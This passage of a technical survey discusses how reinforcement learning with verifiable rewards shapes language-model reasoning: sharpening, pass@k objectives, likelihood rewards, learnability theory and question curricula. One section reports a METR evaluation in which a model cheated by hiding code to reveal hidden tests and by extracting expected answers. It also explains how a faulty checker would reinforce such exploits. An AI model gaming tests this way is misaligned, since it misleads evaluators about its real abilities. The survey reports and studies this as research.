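Training made sound traces four and a half times as common, and it did the same for traces whose errors cancel. The trained model still writes two sound traces for every one with cancelling errors, as the base model did, so the mix of accepted outputs is unchanged. The objective does not distinguish good reasoning from bad when the answer is accepted. Nor does it favor near misses among rejected answers, since traces that were correct until a slip at the end lost probability in the same proportion as those with the worst mistakes.

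The calculation treats each question separately and assumes that the model can represent any distribution over traces. Neither holds in real training. A method that reaches 77 by luck will usually fail on other questions, so sharing weights across questions may favour sound methods, and a theorem shows that it does under certain assumptions. But sharing weights can also cause undesirable changes.

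Dymetman examines one of these. To keep the base model's exact mixture of accepted traces, a network must coordinate its choices at every token, whereas repeating a single trace is easy. If the network can't represent the ideal mixture, weakening the penalty may drive it towards a handful of accepted outputs. He illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three symbols and earns a reward if the third matches the first, but can't see the first when it writes the third. The model put 97% of its probability on three of the nine accepted sequences at 1/β = 5, and on one sequence when the penalty was weakened to 1/β = 10.

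Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a guarantee. If it holds, how easily the network can repeat an accepted trace will partly determine whether that trace survives training, and sound traces aren't necessarily the easiest to repeat. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, so nothing in the reward favors keeping a variety of solutions.

Changing h changes the optimum under the penalty too. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, replaced the average reward with pass@k. They found that the best policy has the same form as before, except that the reward for success is multiplied by k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where p* is the acceptance rate at the new optimum. Solving their equation with β = 0.5 for questions of different difficulty gives these acceptance rates:

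| Base model | Optimum for ordinary reward | Optimum for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Training on pass@8 helps the hardest question most and leaves the easiest nearly unchanged. It doesn't alter the proportions among accepted traces, since its reward also depends only on whether traces are accepted.

Matrenok and colleagues used this result to train for pass@k without drawing k new samples at every step. They estimate each question's success rate from the base model once, before training, and scale the reward accordingly. With models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, training for k above 1 usually improved pass@1 less than training for k = 1, but gave better results when the test allowed many tries.

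### Accepted answers and correct answers

In all these formulas, p is the chance that the checker accepts an output. It equals the chance of a correct answer only if the checker makes no mistakes. With an answer key for 77, the two chances are nearly equal. They can differ more in programming, because a test suite covers only some of what a program should do, and a model may be able to find or tamper with the tests.

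A June 2026 evaluation shows how large the difference can become. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

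The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

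METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show that a faulty reward during training caused the cheating. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. But if a checker in training accepted such outputs, the optimum at β = 0.5 would multiply the odds of a successful exploit against any rejected output by 7.39, the same factor as for an honest solution. An exploit that worked more reliably than honest attempts would gain more.

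### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Many tasks, such as writing a proof or a long explanation, have no checker but do have an example of a good answer. The hidden-variable formula suggests another reward for them. The model writes a trace, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer is given that trace. The model doesn't need to submit an answer, so it can't exploit a test suite. But nothing checks the steps in the trace either.

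*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares several likelihood-based rewards. The probability reward is p(y* | x, z), where y* is the reference answer. On average, this gives the same reward as sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match, but with less noise. The log-probability reward is log p(y* | x, z).

Rewarding the probability of the reference answer can rank policies quite differently from rewarding its log-probability. Suppose a model writes two traces equally often, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.001 after the other. The average probability is about 0.45. The average log-probability is −3.5, the same as if the answer had a probability of only 0.03 after both traces, so the log reward heavily penalises traces that make the reference answer nearly impossible. The log p of maximum-likelihood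 training is different again, because it takes the logarithm after averaging over traces, which gives −0.8 here.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. The Llama model's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, are below. "Most probable tokens" means the model always chose the most probable next token. Perplexity is lower, and better, when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers.

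| Reward | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy, sampled at temperature 1 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Binary | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |

The accuracies in the first column are close, and with only two training runs per method, small differences mean little. On one of the other three combinations of model and dataset, the log-probability reward scored slightly below the binary one. The larger differences are in the other columns. A model trained on log-probability keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so it is less confident when it is wrong, but its sampled answers are also less accurate.

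With long answers, the probability reward mostly failed, because any exact long text has a tiny probability. The log-probability reward still worked, but only about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the answers with no trace, apparently because the model had in effect stopped writing traces. On a set of mathematical proofs, the Qwen model's traces shrank from 226 tokens to about 5, the length of the formatting alone.

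On short-answer problems, the traces also shrank at first under the log-probability reward, but they grew back. They didn't shrink this way under the binary reward or the probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have "no complete explanation", but they found that, before training, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer traces. That would account for the initial shortening, but not for why the traces recovered on short-answer problems and not on proofs.

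They tried to prevent the collapse by strengthening the penalty for diverging from the base model and by penalising short traces. Both kept the traces long but reduced performance. They also first trained the model to give the reference answers after a trace, in case it was not used to doing so. This kept the traces from shrinking, but the final result was no better than fine-tuning without traces.

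One possible explanation is that useful long traces take longer to learn than short ones, because it is harder to tell which of many tokens helped. If so, penalising short traces should have helped, but it didn't. Another possible explanation is that the network can work things out internally as it writes a long answer, so a separate trace adds little. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length, but haven't done so.

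Training time may also be part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues, who used a related reward called JEPO, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

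## When a reasoning process can be learned at all

A reward for right answers can only teach a procedure that training is able to find. For any procedure and any model, there are three separate things to ask about:

- Expressibility: some setting of the model's weights carries out the procedure.
- Teachability: training on demonstrations finds such a setting with a practical amount of data and computation.
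- Discoverability: training on rewards finds one, starting from what the base model already writes.

A model can fail to learn a procedure even when suitable weights exist, because training would take far too long to reach them. It can also fail to discover a procedure that it could be taught, because it earns no reward to learn from if it never writes a successful trace.

### How rare a success can be

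Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 tries, and GRPO samples 16 outputs. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. If all 16 are wrong, the question contributes nothing to the update. On average, training would have to sample the question about 625 times to get one useful group. In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) state more generally that with B samples per question, there is no signal if the chance of success is much smaller than 1/B.

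Long traces easily produce such odds. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model guesses each one right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so blind search needs about a million attempts for one success. If a judge confirmed each right step as the model wrote it, each step would take two guesses on average, and the whole solution about 40. This assumes a judge that never errs and only one acceptable choice per step. Real problems are often easier, since several routes may lead to the answer and a model can recover from some mistakes.

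### Parity, with and without the steps

Much of the theory uses one small problem, finding the parity of d bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is their product. For example, the parity of −1, +1, −1, −1 is −1.

A shallow transformer can compute parity by adding up the bits in one layer and turning the total into the answer in the next. But parity is very hard to learn from examples that contain only the bits and the answer, because a rule that ignores even one bit is right only half the time. Researchers believe that standard networks need a number of examples or training steps that grows exponentially with d.

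Demonstrations that include the intermediate steps remove the difficulty. For the four bits above, the running products are −1, −1, +1, −1, and each one depends only on the previous product and the next bit. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies et al., 2022) showed that the benefit extends beyond this example. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) summarises the result as showing that training on intermediate steps lets a model learn some problems in polynomial time that would otherwise take exponential time.

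*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that apply one fixed next-token rule repeatedly, both when the training data includes the trace and when it hides it. Because every step uses the same rule, the paper obtains bounds on the number of examples needed that do not grow with the length of the trace. Finding the rule may still take a lot of computation. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework and counts an output as wrong if any token in the trace is wrong.

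Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object that such theories assume a single rule that always predicts the exact next token. People word the same step in many ways, and often can't tell which step will work until they try it. The assumption holds for the trace of an efficient deterministic algorithm, such as long multiplication, but in that case we already know the algorithm and have little need to learn it.

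### When good traces are rare in the data

Text from the web probably contains some careful worked solutions among many bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation on a small scale in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Their short texts gave the bits and their parity, while their long texts also gave the running products. They trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token on 50-bit inputs, then switched to reinforcement learning.

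With a quarter of the texts long, the model was still at chance after 50,000 training steps of 256 texts each, when it always chose its most probable token. Sampled at temperature 1, however, it was right 62.5% of the time. It had learned to write the running products correctly and did so in a quarter of its outputs. The rest were short guesses, right half the time:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

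Always choosing the most probable token hid this ability. Let p be the share of long traces. The most probable first token is the first bit, because all long traces and half of the short answers start with it. Among texts that start with that token, long traces have total probability p and short answers have (1 − p)/2. The model therefore stops after one token unless p is above 1/3, and the trained transformers changed behaviour at about that value.

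Training only on outputs with right answers doubles the odds of a long output each round, because every long output is right and only half of the short ones are. One round takes the share of long outputs from p to 2p/(1 + p), for example from 25% to 40%, which is above a third. Starting from 1%, the share takes six rounds to pass a third, and starting from 1 in 10,000, it takes 13. Each round needs enough samples to include some long outputs, which means tens of thousands when the share is 1 in 10,000.

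In the experiments, GRPO that rewarded only the final answer raised accuracy from chance to 100% within a few rounds and lengthened outputs from 1 token to 50. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, outputs sometimes grew longer without becoming accurate. Long traces presumably have to be reliable before rewards can reinforce them. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction eventually succeeded on its own.

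Outputs lengthen during RLVR, as R1-Zero's did. One explanation is that long traces succeed more often, so training makes them more common, even on a problem that a network could in principle solve in one step.

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved a version of the result under narrower conditions. The model in the proof is a series of linear predictors, one for each output position, trained with STaR. The reward checks the whole trace, so the theorem doesn't cover a pure outcome reward, although the experiments do. If the share of long traces also doesn't shrink exponentially as d grows, the number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with d.

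The pattern also appeared on less artificial tasks. When a quarter of the training texts were long, small models' accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers rose from about 0% to 100% after the switch to reinforcement learning. Tsilivis and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with traces in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on traces throughout, but GRPO quickly closed the gap. With further GRPO training, the model surpassed that level and wrote text unlike the fine-tuning traces, perhaps by drawing on its earlier pre-training. In all these experiments, the traces were correct and demonstrated the rewarded task, neither of which is guaranteed in web text.

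### A condition on every step

In the parity experiment, long traces succeeded twice as often as short guesses. Barzilai and colleagues turn this kind of advantage into a condition on each step. They assume that the base model already has a fixed set of operations, and that training only changes how often it picks each one at each step. For operation j at step s, they define the task-advantage ratio:

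ρ(s, j) = P(accepted | the model picks j at step s) / P(accepted | it picks something else)

On average, an update makes an operation more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if the ratio is below 1, even though the checker never checks the step.

Their condition for learning is that at every step, the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above 0, and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. This must be true of the base model and of every policy that picks the right operation at least as often as the base model does at each step. Training then very probably reaches an acceptance rate of at least 1 − ε, after a number of updates proportional to

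(1 + 1/α) · S² · log(S/m) / m²

Here S is the number of steps in the trace, and m is the smaller of ε and p₀, where p₀ is the base model's lowest probability of picking the right operation at any step. Doubling S roughly quadruples the number of updates, as does halving p₀ when p₀ is smaller than ε.

The advantage can be tiny even when successes are common. Suppose the parity depends only on a secret subset of the d bits, and the model decides whether to include each bit. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a right choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are right too. For a base model that chooses at random, α = 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, or about 1 in 524,000 for 20 bits. About half of the outputs earn a reward, but the rewards carry almost no information about which bits to include.

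Learning is much easier when every mistake lowers the chance of success. If each wrong step multiplies that chance by λ, and choices at different steps are independent, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ however long the trace is. For λ = 0.8, this lower bound is 0.25. Barzilai and colleagues think typical reasoning problems are more like this than like parity.

The number of updates does not include the sampling needed to get accepted outputs. For each question, Barzilai and colleagues sample outputs until the checker accepts one, and they train only on accepted outputs. In the earlier example with 20 coin-toss steps, a single mistake ruins the attempt, so right steps have an infinite ratio and the condition holds easily. But the first accepted output still takes about a million samples. In practice, RLVR needs successes to be common enough to sample and right steps to be more common among successes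 than among failures.

A poor base model can lead training to the wrong procedure. In another example from Barzilai and colleagues, the question is the digit 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but it accepts 2, 2 only when the question is 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p each time, an output that begins with 1 succeeds with probability p, and one that begins with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favours 1 only if p is above 1/3. Starting from p = 0.3, someone tracking only the reward would see training appear to work at first, because acceptance rises from 33.5% as the model settles on 2, 2, but it cannot rise above 50%.

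Real training differs from this theory because a real network uses the same weights at every step, so a change that helps one step can harm another, and because training may alter the operations themselves. Barzilai and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed set of operations by citing evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities from pre-training, though this is disputed. They leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

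### Learning to go back

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see three obstacles to learning from worked solutions, which they call distribution drift, lack of search and exponential cost.

Distribution drift arises because the model always sees correct earlier steps during supervised fine-tuning, but in use it builds on its own steps, which may be wrong. In one example, the first step of the trace is a hard parity and each later step multiplies in one more bit. The model learns the later steps almost perfectly but gets the first right only half the time, and the error carries through to the answer. If one question contains 20 separate copies of this problem, the model has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

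The paper illustrates the lack of search with a graph of two parallel tracks, only one of which leads to the exit. Picking the right track at the start requires a hard parity calculation, but following a track to its end is easy and shows whether the choice was right. A model that could return to the start would therefore soon succeed. Textbook solutions rarely include failed attempts, so a model trained on them gets little practice at going back.

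Existing search methods can run into the third obstacle. Tree of Thoughts, for instance, has a language model propose and judge partial solutions. If mistakes show up only much later, a breadth-first version has to keep exponentially many branches. A depth-first version also becomes exponentially slow, because it backtracks only one step at a time.

Their proposed Diligent Learner follows one line of reasoning at a time and can return to any earlier step on it. They prove that it works if a model can efficiently learn to do two things:

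- Given a correct partial trace, write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ.
- Given a wrong trace that is long enough, return to the last correct step.

The model first sees all but the last step of each worked solution and samples several endings. Endings that earn the reward become examples of how to finish, and those that fail become examples of when to go back. After the model is fine-tuned on both, the process repeats from one step earlier. Working backward from the end keeps success likely at each stage, which avoids the million-attempt problem.

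For γ = 0.5, a maximum length of 20 and an error parameter δ of 0.05, the formula shows that the model needs at most 12 attempts per step and goes back at most 209 times to succeed with probability at least 80%.

Under the same formula, the learned skills can fail in only about 1 case in 1,600. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this limit for going back too little, which only adds a few attempts, but going back too far must remain rare. They also assume a validator that reliably judges whether a finished trace explains its answer. They call their two conditions "mild and realistic". That seems fair for the track example, where the mistake becomes clear at the end of the track, but it is less clear for a long proof, where finding the faulty step may be most of the work.

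### Choosing questions the model can sometimes solve

In practice, the easiest way to avoid groups with no successes is to choose different questions. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes questions whose outcomes vary most. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so questions the model always or never solves get no priority. Across several base models, algorithms and datasets, LILO reached higher final accuracy and could do so with a third of the training steps.

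A fixed set of questions runs out of useful ones as the model improves. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, therefore generate questions during training. Their programs create puzzles from adjustable settings, such as how many dice to roll and how many faces each has. For n sampled outputs, they score a puzzle by its "regret":

regret = 0 if no output is right, otherwise 1 − (share of right outputs)

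With 16 samples, one success gives a regret of 0.94, eight give 0.5, and none or all give 0. This favours puzzles that the model can only just solve, whereas LILO's variance is highest at a 50% success rate. The method keeps a collection of settings, samples those with high regret more often, and changes them slightly to create new ones. It also tries some settings at random.

The table compares this with the best alternative on each task. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. In Largest Island, the model must find the size of the largest connected region in a grid, and in Dice, it must calculate the exact probability of an outcome. The model used for Sokoban had already learned to write long traces.

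| Task | Model | Training steps | Best alternative (%) | Frontier learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 200 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Largest Island | Olmo3-7B-Instruct | 500 | 52.0 | 73.7 |
| Dice | Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3 | 71.8 |

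The gains are largest in the two longer runs, where the alternatives stopped improving after roughly 200 steps. On Dice, using regret to choose from a fixed collection of settings gave 31.2%. Adding random new settings raised this to 33.5%, while adding slightly changed versions of existing settings raised it to 62.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from creating new questions close to ones the model could already solve. The method needs a program that can generate and check questions of adjustable difficulty, which doesn't exist for most subjects.

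### Few examples, wrong labels and self-made rewards

Even well-chosen questions may be few or have unreliable answer keys. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests these conditions with Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. It uses only questions that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries, so all its results are for questions that the model could already sometimes solve.

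They first varied the number of training questions from 8 to 2,048. The table gives the results of training on eight mathematics questions. Training reward "levels off" at the step where it first reaches 99% of its maximum, and the gains are measured up to that step, in percentage points. MATH-500 and AMC test mathematics, and SCP-Hard tests science.

| Model | Step where reward levels off | MATH-500 gain | AMC gain | SCP-Hard gain |
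|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

Qwen models trained on eight mathematics questions did about as well on the mathematics tests as those trained on 2,048, after the same number of training steps. Llama needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that take longer to reach their maximum reward learn something general, while those that reach it quickly memorise the answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't fully fit this pattern, since it levelled off sooner than the mathematics version but gained more on MATH-500.

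One test of noisy rewards replaced some right answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a clean key. On mathematics and science, Qwen still improved with 70% wrong, but Llama got worse once 50% were wrong. Qwen also got worse from 50% on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorising whatever the key contained.

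Rewards generated by the model itself did worse. Rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer gave lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same output every time. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own output led to collapse in every setting.

Llama was one of the failing models, but its outputs on mathematics were more varied than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether each trace logically supported its answer, and far fewer of Llama's correct answers passed than of Qwen's. They call this property faithfulness, although it doesn't show that the model used the trace to reach its answer. On science, nearly all the models' traces passed, so the variety among the passing traces, rather than the pass rate, separated good learners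 from bad.

They then tried to repair a failing model before reinforcement learning. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, they trained one version on 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned each on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. After fine-tuning, they ran RLVR with eight questions, with 70% wrong labels, or with majority voting.

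Fine-tuning on traces produced substantial gains with eight questions and with majority voting. Without the extra mathematics training, the gains were smaller, and there was no real improvement under noisy labels. Fine-tuning on final solutions mostly failed, even after the extra mathematics training. These results fit the parity experiments, where rewards worked only once the model could write reliable long traces.

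Fine-tuning on traces also made Llama's reasoning more faithful by the judge's measure, which Rahman and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But fine-tuning changed other things too, such as output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause. Their practical advice depends less on the cause. If training reward has levelled off and test scores are flat, they recommend using the remaining computation for better preparation before reinforcement learning, because more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help.

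## Whether training adds new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more reliable

Some of the theory in the previous section assumes that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2025. Both sides accept that RLVR raises pass@1, but they disagree about whether the additional correct answers come from new reasoning or from more reliable use of existing reasoning.

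### Telling the possibilities apart

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. One explanation for the greater reliability is sharpening, in which training moves probability towards solutions the base model could already produce. If training had added a new ability, the trained model would solve a problem that the base model still fails after a very large number of attempts.

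To test whether training added new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable, an experimenter can sample the base model many times on the problems that the trained model solves. The result depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small. If the base model fails all k attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate p satisfies (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05. This bound is 31% for 8 attempts, 1.2% for 256, and 0.3% for 1,024.

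The answer also depends on whether one counts problems or steps. In an earlier example, a solution needed 20 correct steps and the model got each one right half the time, so it solved the problem about once in a million attempts. If training made each step 95% reliable, the model would succeed in 36% of attempts. Every correct step was already common in the base model's outputs, yet no practical experiment would have found the base model solving the whole problem. Researchers could therefore call the same change either sharpening or a new ability.

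### The argument from repeated sampling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made an influential case that RLVR adds nothing new. Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. With enough attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model.
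2. If a model solves a problem at least once in a realistic number of attempts, it could already solve that problem.
3. RLVR therefore gives the model no new reasoning ability, and it even narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

A trained model can be better on average and still have a lower pass@k than its base model when k is large. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but from seven attempts onwards the base model has the higher pass@k. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

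Yue and colleagues found this crossover in models of up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model on competition problems, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

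In later measurements, the base model also catches up with the trained one but overtakes it only slightly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) drew 512 samples per problem from two Qwen3 base models and their trained versions. At 256 attempts, the 4-billion-parameter base model scored 61.6% against 61.4% for the trained one, and the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 68.3% against 66.8%. The result also depends on the training objective, since models trained with MaxRL mostly stayed ahead of their base models.

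#### Luck and the choice of k

The second premise could fail if the base model reaches right answers by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model's guesses are better than random, so its chances of a lucky hit are higher.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the traces that led to them on problems a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one trace with sound reasoning. The trained model also had 25, of which 23 had a sound trace. On AIME 2024, the base model had seven. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had a sound trace, compared with four of six for the trained model. These are small numbers, especially for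 AIME, but they suggest that luck isn't the main reason the base model catches up. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, where an answer has to pass a whole test suite.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is harder to defend. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing random tokens would eventually write a correct solution, so counting a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeds only makes sense for a limited number of attempts. They consider 128 or 1,024 realistic, which is true for an experimenter who can pick out the one right answer with an answer key. A student given 1,023 wrong answers and one right one learns very little unless they can check the answers. Whether a model that succeeds this rarely "can" solve the problem depends partly on how the word is defined.

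#### What follows from the premises

Training could make some problems solvable and others unsolvable without changing the total solved, but this seems to have been rare. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), Yue and colleagues found that only the trained model solved 0 to 1% of problems on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, at up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's traces, as expected under sharpening.

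Their evidence supports a conclusion only about the training recipes they tested, and they say so. They found that distillation could expand the range of problems a model solves, so the limit doesn't come from the network itself. RLVR would tend to stay within what the base model can do because the model learns nothing from a group of samples that all fail.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to expand what models can solve by adding a small amount of teacher data to RLVR. They sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's traces for 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO on a wider set chosen for its difficulty. Across five models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage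 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that RLVR can build on a small amount of new material, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can expand what a model solves, because every round began with the teacher's traces.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Pass@k compares finished answers, so it gives little information about what changed inside them. Zhang and colleagues altered how the base model writes to find which changes matter. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior supervised fine-tuning, which raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025. They then measured how much of this gain the base model could recover with different kinds of help.

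Their main method, which they call RL-replace, lets the base model borrow individual tokens:

1. Both models read the question and everything written so far, and each names its most probable next token.
2. If the two tokens differ, the method writes the trained model's token.
3. If they agree, the method samples the next token from the base model.

The table shows the results with 16 attempts per problem. "Recovered" is the share of the trained model's pass@1 gain.

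| Who writes the answer | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 | – |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.48 | 20.83 | None |
| Base model, with power sampling at selected positions | 9.84 | 24.17 | None |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's most probable token where the two disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 | 51% |
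| Base model, borrowing the trained model's token where the two disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 | 100% |

The trained model's tokens made up about 4% of the text, yet they recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

Even at four percent, about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model, since the answers averaged 6,217 tokens. Each of those tokens also affects everything the base model generates after it. The answers became nearly twice as long as those the base model writes alone, and almost as long as the trained model's.

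#### The opening word and later choices

The trained model almost always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing only the base model's first word to be "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, presumably because that word leads into a writing style in which the base model already reasons better. Adding the next word, "I", didn't help further.

Borrowing later tokens from the trained model after the same opening added another 5.2 points. Some of this gain could have come from not sampling at uncertain moments, so Zhang and colleagues also tried using the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, which added only 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on which token the trained model chose.

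The choices are hard to summarise. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and many probably made no difference, but others were clearly useful. In one case, the base model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, and the trained model's "Wait" led to a check for double counting.

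But writing "Wait" more often is not enough, because it also matters where the word appears. Rules that inserted it at fixed points roughly halved accuracy. When a rule inserted it wherever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer.

#### Why power sampling falls short

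Power sampling directly tests one kind of sharpening without any training. It samples whole outputs in proportion to a power of their probability p, here p⁴, rather than p itself. If one output is twice as likely as another under the original model, it becomes 16 times as likely. Karan and Du, who developed the method, reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500. On AIME, it didn't consistently beat always choosing the most probable token. It also produced more answers that got stuck repeating themselves or never reached a conclusion, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have lowered its scores.

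For these problems and settings, this result rules out the explanation that the base model only needed to be more confident, but it doesn't refute sharpening in general. Power sampling makes outputs that are already likely under the base model more probable, whether or not they are right, while RLVR does this for outputs that the checker accepts, which may be very unlikely on a hard problem. If the base model's most probable solution is wrong, power sampling makes results worse, but RLVR can still strengthen a rare correct solution.

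#### More coverage than either model

RL-replace also did well with many attempts, solving 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer reached only 61.5%, so the improvement came from combining them within an answer. RL-replace's outputs were more varied than the trained model's, which may be why it solved more problems, but Zhang and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

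This makes it harder to conclude from pass@k that training adds nothing new. The trained model's own coverage underestimates how useful its choices are, because training also made its outputs less varied. But the lead over the base model is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points), and the method runs two models at every step. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

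### Format, random rewards and easy gains

A model's score can rise without any change in its reasoning if the checker could not read its earlier answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened most were for arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

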